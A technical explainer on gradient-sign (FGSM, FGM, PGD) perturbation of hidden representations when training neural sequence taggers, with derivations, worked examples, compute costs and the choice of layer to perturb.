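# Gradient-sign perturbation of hidden representations in training neural sequence taggers

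## Sequence taggers, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and adversarial training

A sequence tagger is a model that assigns one label to each unit of a text, usually each word. The labels may be parts of speech, such as noun or verb, or mark the names of people, places and organisations. A neural tagger turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through several layers to produce the labels. Such models tend to do well on text that resembles their training data and less well on text with typing errors, unfamiliar subject matter or deliberate tampering.

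One way to make taggers more robust is to alter the vectors during training. At each step, a program computes a small shift in the vectors that raises the tagger's error, applies it, and then adjusts the tagger's weights so that it gives the right labels despite the shift. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a way to find the shift with little computation. It comes from research on image classifiers and needed some adapting for text.

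### From a sentence to labels

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and classifying each one by type. In the common IOB scheme, B marks the first word of a name, I marks any later word of the same name, and O marks a word outside all names. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) uses the example sentence "Mark Watney visited Mars". Its correct labels are B-PER, I-PER, O and B-LOC, because "Mark Watney" is a person and "Mars" is a location.

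The tagger first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word. In Lample and colleagues' English tagger, the embedding has 100 numbers learned from a large unlabelled corpus, joined to 50 more that a small network computes from the word's spelling. At this stage "Mars" has the same vector whether the sentence is about the planet or the chocolate company.

The encoder adds context to each word's representation. In the taggers of the mid-2010s, it was usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a pair of recurrent networks that read the sentence in opposite directions. Each network retains information about the words it has already read. For every word, the program joins the two outputs into one vector h, the word's hidden representation, so the h for "Mars" now depends on "visited". A final linear layer turns each h into one score per possible label.

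The simplest way to get from scores to labels is a softmax, which converts the scores for one word into probabilities that add up to one. Each word then gets its most probable label, whatever its neighbours get. That is a weakness for names, because some label sequences make no sense: I-PER cannot follow B-LOC. A conditional random field (CRF) deals with this by scoring the whole sequence at once. If P(i, y) is the encoder's score for label y on word i, and A(y, y′) is a learned score for label y′ coming directly after label y, then a sequence y₁ … yₙ for the sentence X has the score

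s(X, y) = Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) + Σ P(i, yᵢ)

and its probability is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all possible sequences. With five labels and four words there are 625 of those. The sum never has to be written out, since each transition score involves only two neighbouring labels and dynamic programming can exploit that. Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, were the first to try a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF on the standard tagging benchmarks, and they reported accuracy at or close to the best then known.

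Transformers have since become the standard encoders. They compute each word's vector by weighing all the other words in the sentence, and developers first train them on huge amounts of unlabeled text. *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) reports a mean score of 66.46 across twelve name-recognition data sets for a pretrained transformer with a plain output layer, against 51.82 for the best bidirectional recurrent encoders without pretraining. The pipeline is otherwise the same.

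The loss, L, is a single number that measures how wrong the tagger is during training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tagger gives to the correct labels, computed word by word for a softmax and over the whole sequence for a CRF. Backpropagation computes how L would change with each weight, and the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

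The two usual scores for a finished tagger are token accuracy and span F1, and they can differ widely. Suppose the tagger labels "Mark" as B-PER, "Watney" as O, and the other two words correctly. Three of the four labels are right, so token accuracy is 75%. Span F1 is calculated over whole names. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder), which presents the most widely used English benchmark, counts a name as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Precision is the share of the tagger's names that are correct, recall is the share of the true names that it found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The tagger found "Mark" and "Mars" where the reference has "Mark Watney" and "Mars", so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. *DeformAr* (2025), a work on evaluating name recognition, has a similar case in which four of five tokens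 count as correct although one of the two names has the wrong boundary.

Researchers normally report accuracy for parts of speech and span F1 for names, because names are rare. The CoNLL-2003 English test set has 46,435 tokens and only 5,648 names, so a tagger that labelled every token O (outside a name) would get most tokens right without finding any names. When Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder resampled the test sentences to estimate the effect of chance, the best system's F1 of 88.76 had a margin of about 0.7 points either way. Two systems run on the same sentences can differ reliably by less than that, but a gain of a few tenths of a point could still be due to chance.

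### The gradient-sign step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the practice to 2004 work on e-mails altered to evade spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they searched for the smallest change to an image that would move it into a different class. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly, which shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

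Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial directions with a slow numerical search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced that search with a one-line formula, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM).

Write L(x) for the loss on an input x with its correct label, holding the model's weights fixed, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to x: one number per coordinate of x, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate grows. Backpropagation yields g at about the cost of an ordinary training pass. For a small shift δ the loss is roughly linear:

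L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Now allow every coordinate to move by at most ε, which is to say that the maximum norm of δ is at most ε. Each term in the sum depends on one coordinate only, so each can be made as large as possible by itself. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε; if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Hence

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. For logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, the result is exact: no other shift within the bound does more damage. For deeper networks it is an approximation that worsens as ε grows.

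The formula may also explain why tiny changes do so much harm. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift changes the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On digit images, FGSM with ε = 0.25 in the maximum norm raised one network's error rate from under 2% to 89.4%.

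A different bound gives a different step. Suppose that the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ instead of to each coordinate. The linear sum is then largest when δ points along the gradient itself:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the Fast Gradient Method (FGM), and its predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives a short proof that the FGM and FGSM steps are each optimal under their own norm bound, up to an error of order ε². *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives a closed formula for the step under any ℓp norm, which yields FGM when p = 2 and FGSM as p goes to infinity.

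A small example shows how FGSM and FGM differ. Let g = (0.9, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1. FGSM moves the three coordinates by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. FGM moves them by about 0.099, −0.011 and 0.002, so nearly the whole step goes into the most influential coordinate. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a coordinate with almost no influence moves as far as the most influential one. In n dimensions, an FGSM step also has Euclidean length ε√n, compared with ε for FGM. The same ε can therefore produce perturbations of very different sizes, and a reported value means little unless the norm is also given.

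Both take one step and trust the straight-line approximation all the way. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Starting from x, or from a random point near it, it repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

where η is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the allowed region. For the maximum norm, Π simply clips any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its starting value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as a sign that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. The price is time, since every extra step needs another pass through the network.

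### Training on the shifted input

Mądry and colleagues also gave the clearest statement of what adversarial training is after. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the worst loss within reach:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

FGSM, FGM and PGD are all ways of approximating the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had not gone quite so far in their own training, and kept the clean example in the mix:

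L_mix = α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)))

They used an initial guess of α = 0.5 throughout, without tuning it. The program computes a new shift from the current weights at every training step. It treats that shift as a constant when it updates the weights, because the sign function has zero gradient almost everywhere.

On digit images, FGSM training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error on unmodified images, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a first network, and this improvement later attracted researchers working on language. The 17.9% error was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, however, and Mądry and colleagues point to later work that exposed serious shortcomings in one-step training.

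### Why text moved the method from words to vectors

A gradient step can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it has no direct meaning for text because words can't change by small amounts. "Visited" can be replaced with "toured" or misspelled as "visitd", but there is nothing in between. In the spring of 2016, two groups dealt with this problem in opposite ways.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128-dimensional embeddings. For a given word, they computed whether each coordinate of its embedding should increase or decrease to change the classification. Because the altered review had to consist of dictionary words, they then substituted the word whose difference from the original best matched those signs,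 and repeated the process with other words until the model gave the wrong answer. Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 made the model misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. Some substitutions would be obvious to a human reader, such as replacing the opening "I" of one review with "Excellent", and the researchers left grammar to future work.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) added the perturbation to the word embeddings during training, even though the resulting vectors correspond to no word. An attacker can choose the input words but cannot normally alter their embeddings, so they described the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They used it instead as regularisation, to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely so that it would do better on new text.

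"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" used FGM rather than FGSM. It applied FGM to the concatenated embeddings of the entire text, so the perturbation had a fixed total length and the most sensitive words received most of it. FGSM would move every word by the same distance, except where gradient coordinates are zero. Because a network can make a fixed-size perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings, the method rescaled the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, weighting each word by its frequency. On film reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels and can therefore also learn from unlabelled reviews. Random perturbations did worse than every adversarial version. However, the model assigned one label to a whole review, whereas a tagger has to label each word correctly.

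The derivation applies to any vector x inside the network, not only to embeddings, because the loss has a gradient with respect to each one. The same formula can therefore shift the hidden representations h.

### Two other methods under the same name

Papers on taggers also use "adversarial training" for two different techniques that each add a second network with its own weights. Neither technique computes a perturbation that raises the tagging loss.

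In one of them, the second network is a discriminator that judges sequences of labels. Ezquerro and colleagues trained a tagger this way, using a simplified version of a 2024 design by Tong and colleagues. The discriminator receives the sentence with either the correct labels or the tagger's predicted probabilities, and learns to mark which words have wrong labels. The tagger minimises its ordinary loss plus a term that falls when the discriminator accepts its output as correct. Across the twelve name-recognition data sets, the mean span F1 was 66.78, against 66.46 for the same transformer without a discriminator. Nearly all of that difference comes from one small set of Chinese social-media posts, where the score rose from 38.58 to 42.29. The plain tagger did better on six of the twelve sets.

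The other technique uses a domain classifier to help one tagger serve several subject areas. *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning for Slot Filling in Spoken Language Understanding* (Liu and Lane, 2017) applies it to slot filling, which means labelling the useful details in a spoken request, such as the destination in a question about flights. The classifier is trained to predict from the hidden representations whether a sentence is about flights, restaurants or films. During backpropagation, the program reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce representations from which the domain is hard to recover. A coefficient λ sets the strength of this effect. With λ = 0.01, F1 on the combined data rose from 76.03 to 76.55, and with λ = 1 it dropped to 66.66. Unlike gradient-sign perturbation, this method uses the reversed gradient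 only to update the encoder's weights, and it passes the representations to the tagger's output layer unperturbed.

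## One training step with a perturbed hidden representation

To perturb a hidden representation, the training program divides the tagger into two parts at a chosen layer. The lower part, E, turns a sentence x into hidden representations h, one vector per word. The upper part, U, turns h into label scores and includes the CRF if the tagger has one. The procedure is the same for any choice of layer.

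Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this split and write the training objective as

min over the weights of E and U of the sum over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(U(E(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with δ moved from the input to h. "Latent adversarial training" is the usual name for it in work on large language models, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) defines it in the same way for the representations at any layer of a transformer. FGSM replaces the inner maximum with a single step. With a clean term added, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' original recipe, one training step runs as follows:

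1. Run the lower part on the sentence and keep its output, h = E(x).
2. Run the upper part on h and compute the clean loss, L_clean, from the correct labels y.
3. Backpropagate L_clean through U as far as h. The result, g, has one number for each coordinate of each word's vector.
4. Set δ = ε · sign(g), and treat δ as a constant from here on.
5. Run U again, this time on h + δ, and compute the loss L_adv from the same labels y.
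6. Combine the losses: L_mix = α · L_clean + (1 − α) · L_adv.
7. Backpropagate L_mix, update the weights and discard δ.

The finished tagger runs E and U with no shift between them.

Holding δ constant in step 4 loses nothing with FGSM, because the sign function has no useful derivative. An FGM step does have a useful derivative, so the program must explicitly block it. Miyato and colleagues do so by computing the perturbation from a constant copy of the current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried keeping the derivative, with steps along the scaled gradient, so that training could account for how the perturbation would change with the weights. The regularising effect was much weaker, perhaps because those perturbations were easier to resist.

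Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, trained a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF by nearly the same steps. They set α to 0.5 and computed one gradient of the CRF loss for the whole sentence. But they perturbed the word and character embeddings, so their E is little more than a lookup table, and used FGM in step 4.

### The step worked by hand

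Suppose U computes a single score, s = w · h, for one word, and a high score means the word belongs to a name. The correct answer is 1 (yes), and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Let h = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), w = (1, −2, 0.5) and ε = 0.1.

The clean score is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.721 for the correct answer and a loss of 0.327. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 0.721 − 1 = −0.279. Multiplying by w gives the gradient at h:

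g = −0.279 · (1, −2, 0.5) = (−0.279, 0.558, −0.139)

The gradient's signs are (−, +, −), so δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the perturbed representation is (0.4, −0.1, 0). The new score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.60, and the new loss is 0.437. The score falls by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression in general. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.098. The actual rise is larger, 0.111, because the loss curve steepens as the score drops.

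For a fair comparison, an FGM step should have the same Euclidean length as this one, 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173.

| Step | Shift in h | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.327 |
| FGSM | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.60 | 0.437 |
| FGM of equal length | (−0.076, 0.151, −0.038) | 0.553 | 0.454 |

FGM raises the loss slightly more than a gradient-sign perturbation of the same length. It moves the second coordinate, which has the largest weight, by 0.151, more than a limit of 0.1 per coordinate would allow.

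The update in step 7 combines the gradients from the clean and perturbed passes. In the perturbed pass, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.646, so the gradient at the representation is −0.354 · w instead of −0.279 · w. The gradient passed to the lower part therefore has the same direction as the clean one but is about 27% larger. The effect on w varies by coordinate. Ordinary training would raise the third weight in proportion to 0.028. With α = 0.5, the increase is half as large, because the shift has reduced the third coordinate to zero and the perturbed pass contributes nothing to its weight.

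### Where the gradient comes from in a tagger

A real tagger has several labels and many words, but the gradient still starts as a set of errors at the label scores. For a CRF, the loss is L = log Z − s(X, y), where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all possible label sequences. *Phrase Grounding by Soft-Label Chain Conditional Random Field* (2019) gives the derivative of this loss with respect to the score of one whole sequence: the model's probability for that sequence, minus 1 if it is the correct one. The label score P(i, k) appears once in every sequence that gives label k to word i, and in no others. Adding up the derivatives for those sequences gives

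∂L/∂P(i, k) = p(yᵢ = k | X) − 1 if k is the correct label of word i

∂L/∂P(i, k) = p(yᵢ = k | X) − 0 if it is not

Here p(yᵢ = k | X) is the marginal probability of label k at position i, which is the total probability of all label sequences with k at that position. If the tagger gives "Mars" probabilities of 0.7 for B-LOC, 0.2 for B-PER and 0.1 for O, and B-LOC is correct, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula is the same for a softmax output, except that each probability is computed from one word's scores alone.

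Programs used to compute marginals with the forward-backward algorithm, but they can also use backpropagation, because the marginal probability of a label equals the derivative of log Z with respect to that label's score. *SynJax* (2023) and *Torch-Struct* (2020), two software libraries for models of this kind, rely on this identity. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the practice for a chain CRF is to compute log Z by dynamic programming and get the gradient by automatic differentiation. Step 3 therefore needs no special code for a CRF.

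Backpropagation then carries the errors to h. If the label scores are a linear function of the word's vector, P(i, ·) = W hᵢ + b, the gradient at hᵢ is the sum of the labels' weight vectors, each multiplied by that label's error. Recent taggers still compute label scores this way. For example, *DAMASHA* (Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear layer and a CRF on top of transformer encoders to mark which words of a mixed text an AI system wrote, though it does not perturb the hidden representations in training.

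With only two labels, the errors are −q and q, where q is the probability of the wrong label, and the gradient is q times the difference between the two weight vectors. The sign of the gradient does not depend on q, so directly below the output layer, FGSM shifts the representation of every word with the same correct label by the same vector, whether the tagger was nearly certain or badly wrong.

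With three or more labels, the direction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels. A CRF's transition scores let an error on one word change that division for the next. In the "Mark Watney" example, the correct label for "Watney" is I-PER. Suppose that one coordinate of h has a weight of 0 for I-PER, 1 for B-PER and −1 for O. The gradient at that coordinate is p(B-PER) − p(O). If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient is positive and FGSM raises the coordinate by ε. Now suppose the tagger wrongly favours O for "Mark". I-PER cannot follow O, and a learned transition score may favour O after O, so the probabilities for "Watney" might become 0.15 for B-PER and 0.45 for O. The gradient is then negative, and FGSM lowers the coordinate by ε.

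*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) derives gradients for a related loss, which scores one word's label given all the other labels. The result is again an error vector multiplied by the word's features. Because the other labels are fixed, the tagger's uncertainty about "Mark" could not affect "Watney" through the CRF.

Layers inside U can also connect words. If U contains another recurrent layer or attention, each word's label scores depend on the vectors of many words. The gradient at "visited" then includes a contribution from the error at "Mars", even with a plain softmax output. FGSM turns that contribution into a full step, however small it is.

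### Which weights learn

What the tagger learns from the perturbed pass depends on whether h stays connected to the lower part, as it does in the seven steps above. Since δ is a constant, any change in h changes h + δ by the same amount, so the gradient that enters E is a weighted average of the gradients at h and h + δ. Both parts therefore learn from both losses. E can learn to produce representations that leave more room for error, but it can also make the perturbation relatively smaller by producing larger representations. Miyato and colleagues prevented this at the embeddings by rescaling them.

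A programmer can instead detach h, which means passing its values to U without the record of how E computed them. If the program detaches h only in the perturbed pass, U learns from both losses and E learns only from the clean loss. If it detaches h in both passes, E does not learn.

Freezing the encoder also has that last effect, but does so by excluding E's weights from the update. Step 3 still works because it needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to h. As long as dropout is off in E, a sentence's representations never change, so the program can compute them once and store them. With E frozen, only U can adapt, and its capacity to do so may be limited. In the three-number example, U is a single linear layer, and FGSM lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, regardless of h. Training can counter this only by changing those weights or by making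 the clean score high enough to remain adequate after the reduction.

Hidden representations can change during training even when the base model is frozen. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to language models with their original weights frozen, and trains small added matrices called adapters, which amount to about 2.1% of the parameters. The adapters sit throughout the network, including below the perturbed layers, so the representations at those layers continue to change during training.

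### Padding and dropout

A batch usually contains sentences of different lengths, and the program pads the shorter ones with dummy positions. Both the loss and the perturbation must ignore these positions. If a recurrent layer reads through the padding, or attention does not mask it, backpropagation can return a very small gradient there, and the sign function turns even a value of 0.000000001 into a full step of ε. The program should therefore multiply δ by a mask that is 1 for real words and 0 for padding. With FGM, it should also compute the gradient's norm separately for each sentence. Otherwise one difficult sentence can receive most of the perturbation meant for the whole batch.

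Dropout sets a random selection of values to zero on each training pass. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that if the selection changes between passes, the program computes the perturbation for one network and applies it to another. They perturbed embeddings over several gradient steps and solved the problem by using the same dropout mask in every step. Here, dropout inside U causes this problem, but dropout inside E does not, because the program computes h only once.

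Using a new dropout mask in the second pass can remove much of the perturbation. Yasunaga and colleagues' tagger applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the LSTM outputs, a plausible place for a hidden-layer perturbation. Suppose a program perturbs those outputs just before dropout. In the first pass, dropout zeroes about half the coordinates, so their gradient is zero and FGSM leaves them unchanged. If the second pass reuses the mask, all the shifted coordinates reach the layers above, but a new mask removes about half of them, leaving shifts in only about a quarter of all coordinates.

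If the program perturbs the vectors after dropout, the zeroed coordinates usually have a nonzero gradient, and FGSM sets each of them to ε or −ε. This partly undoes the dropout. Miyato and colleagues nevertheless obtained their best results by generating the perturbation after dropout. However, they perturbed embeddings with FGM, which moves a coordinate very little if it has little influence on the loss.

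### What the extra pass costs

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, estimate that one epoch of FGSM training on perturbed inputs takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training, because each step needs one backward pass for the perturbation and another for the weights. Perturbing a hidden representation takes less, because the part of the network that computes it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

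To get the full saving, the program has to keep the weight gradients from step 3. Zhu and colleagues note that backpropagation produces these with almost no extra computation while it computes the gradient of the inputs. The program then runs L_adv backwards through U, takes the weighted average of the two gradients at h, and sends that average through E once. If U accounts for a share b of the computation, a training step takes about 1 + b times as much computation as an ordinary step. In a 12-layer transformer perturbed after layer 8, b is roughly one third, so the step takes about a third more computation than usual. If the perturbation is applied at the embeddings, b is close to 1 and the computation nearly doubles. A simpler program that discards the results of step 3 and backpropagates the whole of L_mix in step 7 needs one more backward pass through U.

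### Cheaper and stronger variants

In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) avoid the extra pass by reusing old gradients. Their method, designed for image classifiers, stores the sign of the gradient at several hidden layers for each batch. On the next batch, it adds ε times the stored signs to the new activations during the forward pass. The backward pass supplies the gradients for the weights and replaces the stored signs. The first batch runs without perturbation because no signs are stored yet. The basic version has no clean loss term. The method also multiplies ε at each layer by the range of the gradients there, so the step size varies between layers.

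The shift on each image therefore comes from a different image. The method depends on examples at the same position in successive batches rarely sharing a label, which random shuffling achieved in the image experiments. Sentences fit this scheme less well because they vary in length, so a stored vector may have no matching word in the next batch. In name recognition, most words also have the label O, so labels would often match even after shuffling.

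"Free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues describe as an earlier attempt to save time, repeats each batch for several rounds. In each round, a single backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, and the program runs fewer epochs to compensate. Zhu and colleagues object that each new perturbation then comes from weights that the program has just changed.

A random start makes one-step training more reliable but not faster. The program draws each coordinate of δ at random between −ε and ε, computes the gradient at that point, takes a sign step and clips any coordinate that falls outside that range. Wong and colleagues tested this on small colour images with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Against a strong PGD attack, a network trained with FGSM from a zero start had 0% accuracy, compared with 44% for one trained from a random start. Both networks scored about 85%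 on unmodified images, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the failure, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well as a random start, at 42%.

The random start also weakens the average step. If the gradient's signs are the same everywhere within the bound, as in the three-number example, a coordinate ends up an average of 0.75ε in the harmful direction, because coordinates that start on the wrong side do not reach the limit. The average score in the example would be about 0.69 instead of 0.60. Wong and colleagues got their best result, 46% accuracy, by lengthening the step to 1.25ε, but a step of 2ε brought accuracy back to 0%. At a hidden layer, a random start also requires an additional pass through U if the program keeps the clean loss, because the step needs the gradient at the random starting point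 rather than at h.

Several steps approximate the worst perturbation better than one. Casper and colleagues use PGD on hidden layers and also clip the perturbed values to the range of unperturbed values in the current batch, to keep representations out of regions the network never uses. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses eight steps at four depths of the network, within a Euclidean radius of 2.0. Taking K steps from a zero start requires about as much compute as 1 + Kb ordinary training steps. Eight steps would require the compute of about 3.7 ordinary steps after layer 8 of 12, and of nearly 9 at the embeddings.

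Ordinary PGD training discards the weight gradients from the intermediate steps. Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB averages them and updates the weights once, so the network learns from the perturbation at every step. It perturbs embeddings and moves along the normalised gradient, not its sign. The same averaging would work at a hidden layer, since the backward passes through U already produce all the gradients it needs.

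In Wong and colleagues' image experiments, training with seven-step PGD gave 51% accuracy under attack but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for single-step training with the same general speed-ups. For a tagger, the main aim is to do better on natural text rather than under a gradient attack, so the extra steps are worthwhile only if they improve F1 or tagging accuracy enough to justify the longer training.

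### A published example with clinical data

In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) add FGSM noise to a hidden representation in a network of three fully connected layers. The network predicts from blood tests and vital signs whether a hospital patient will test positive for COVID-19. At a chosen layer, the method computes h′ = h + η, where η is ε times the sign of the gradient. It uses Goodfellow and colleagues' mixed loss, with α usually 0.5, and runs backpropagation once for the perturbed loss and once for the clean one. The perturbed model needed 30 epochs of training, compared with 15 for the others.

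Unlike the seven steps above, the formula for η uses the predicted label instead of the correct one. When a yes-or-no prediction is wrong, a step that raises the loss on the predicted label moves the representation towards the correct answer, so the perturbation makes the task easier for exactly the patients the network gets wrong. The prediction also has to be a definite 0 or 1, because using the predicted probability as the target would make the gradient zero. According to the software description, the program copies the parameters of the perturbed layer, injects the noise and then restores them. Shifting h doesn't change the parameters, so they wouldn't need to be restored, and anyone reproducing the work would have to decide whether to follow the formula or the description.

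Rohanian and colleagues wanted to make patients' age, sex or ethnicity harder to recover from the hidden representations. They measured recovery by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. A separate network, trained only on the ordinary model's representations to infer age, scored 0.81 on those representations and 0.47 on the perturbed model's. A network trained on the perturbed model's representations might have scored higher, so the drop does not prove that the information was gone. On patients from Bedfordshire, whose data were not used in training, the AUC for predicting COVID-19 was 0.81 with the perturbed model and 0.86 with the ordinary one.

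## Choosing the layer to perturb

The training step works the same way at any layer, so the designer has to choose where E ends and U begins. The natural places in a tagger are the embeddings, a middle layer of the encoder, and the encoder's output just below the label scores. A shift at each place resembles a different kind of error and trains a different set of weights. Researchers have compared perturbing input and hidden layers in image classifiers and language models, but their results conflict and apply only partly to taggers.

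### Three places in a tagger

Perturbing the embeddings resembles changing the wording. In "Mark Watney visited Mars", it can move the vector for "visited" part of the way towards "toured" or "founded". In a tagger that also has character embeddings, such as Yasunaga and colleagues', it can resemble changing the spelling. Every weight above the lookup table trains on the perturbed sentence. The change also affects the vectors for other words, because the encoder mixes the altered "visited" into its vector for "Mars". However, the upper layers receive only variations that a small change in the embeddings can cause. If the lower layers smooth out the shift, the label scores hardly change and the upper layers learn little from it.

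At a middle layer, the vector for "Mars" already depends on whether the sentence is about the planet or the chocolate company. Perturbing that vector can push it from one reading towards the other without changing any word, much like an error the lower layers might make on unfamiliar text. The layers above the perturbation train on the shifted vectors. The layers below it process only the clean sentence, and the perturbed loss affects them only through its gradient, which favours vectors that are harder to disturb. The perturbation therefore doesn't train these lower layers on misspelled or unusual words.

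Middle-layer training can still cover some real changes of wording. Let x′ be a variant of the sentence x with the same number of words and the same labels. If no coordinate of E(x′) differs from the same coordinate of E(x) by more than ε, then

L(U(E(x′)), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(U(E(x) + δ), y)

because the difference E(x′) − E(x) is itself one of the permitted shifts. A tagger that keeps the right-hand side low will do well on x′, whatever the change in wording was. In practice this is no guarantee, since FGSM only estimates the maximum and a misspelling may move h much further than ε. There is also a limit that applies at every layer. The perturbation δ has exactly one vector for each vector in the sentence, so it can't imitate a word that someone has added, left out or split in two.

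If the perturbation is applied directly below the label scores, only the output layer trains on shifted vectors. With two labels, as the previous section showed, FGSM moves every word with the same correct label by the same vector. The shift therefore doesn't reflect the particular sentence and only forces a wider margin between the right and wrong scores. In the three-number example, it lowered the score by 0.35 for any h. The encoder can compensate by moving h further from the boundary. If h came from an LSTM, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, it could at best approach (1, −1, 1), where the clean score is 3.5 and the perturbed score is 3.15. A shift at this point can't train the encoder to handle a disturbance that passes from one word to another, because moving the vector for "visited" doesn't change the label scores for "Mars" and influences its label only through a CRF's transitions.

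Cost favours the later layers, since they leave less of the network in U.

### Vectors that no sentence produces

A shifted hidden vector usually does not correspond to any possible sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, most of them nonsense, and with dropout off each produces one set of hidden vectors. These sequences therefore produce a finite number of hidden vectors, while the region within ε of any h contains infinitely many points. The same is true of embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues accepted when they gave up on defending against an attacker.

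Perturbing a hidden layer can also produce values that no input, real or artificial, could give. An LSTM output can never exceed 1, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 may move a coordinate from 0.95 to 1.05. The layers above then train on a vector they will never receive when the tagger is in use.

Casper and colleagues treat the mismatch as an advantage. They are concerned that developers can't list in advance all the inputs on which a model will fail, not that someone will tamper with its hidden vectors after training. Searching among hidden vectors can expose a failure even when nobody has found an input that triggers it. The search can also reach vectors that no real input would produce, and they reason that a model that withstands this larger set of disturbances should also withstand the real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had defended adversarial images on similar grounds, arguing that such images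 are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in how the model separates the classes.

One objection to perturbing a hidden layer is that the model may use some of its limited capacity on vectors that never occur. A shift may also remove everything that distinguishes Mars the planet from Mars the company. No upper layer can then recover the right label, and training on the shifted vector only adds noise. Neither argument shows how often harmless or useless shifts dominate, so the layer has to be chosen by experiment.

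### Conflicting results from image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations worked best as regularisation when applied to the hidden layers of a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues revisited the question with FGSM and described the overall evidence as inconsistent. In networks with unbounded activations, they found it usually better to perturb only the input, because the hidden activations could become very large relative to the fixed ε. In a model whose activations level off, perturbing the input worked about as well as perturbing the hidden layers.

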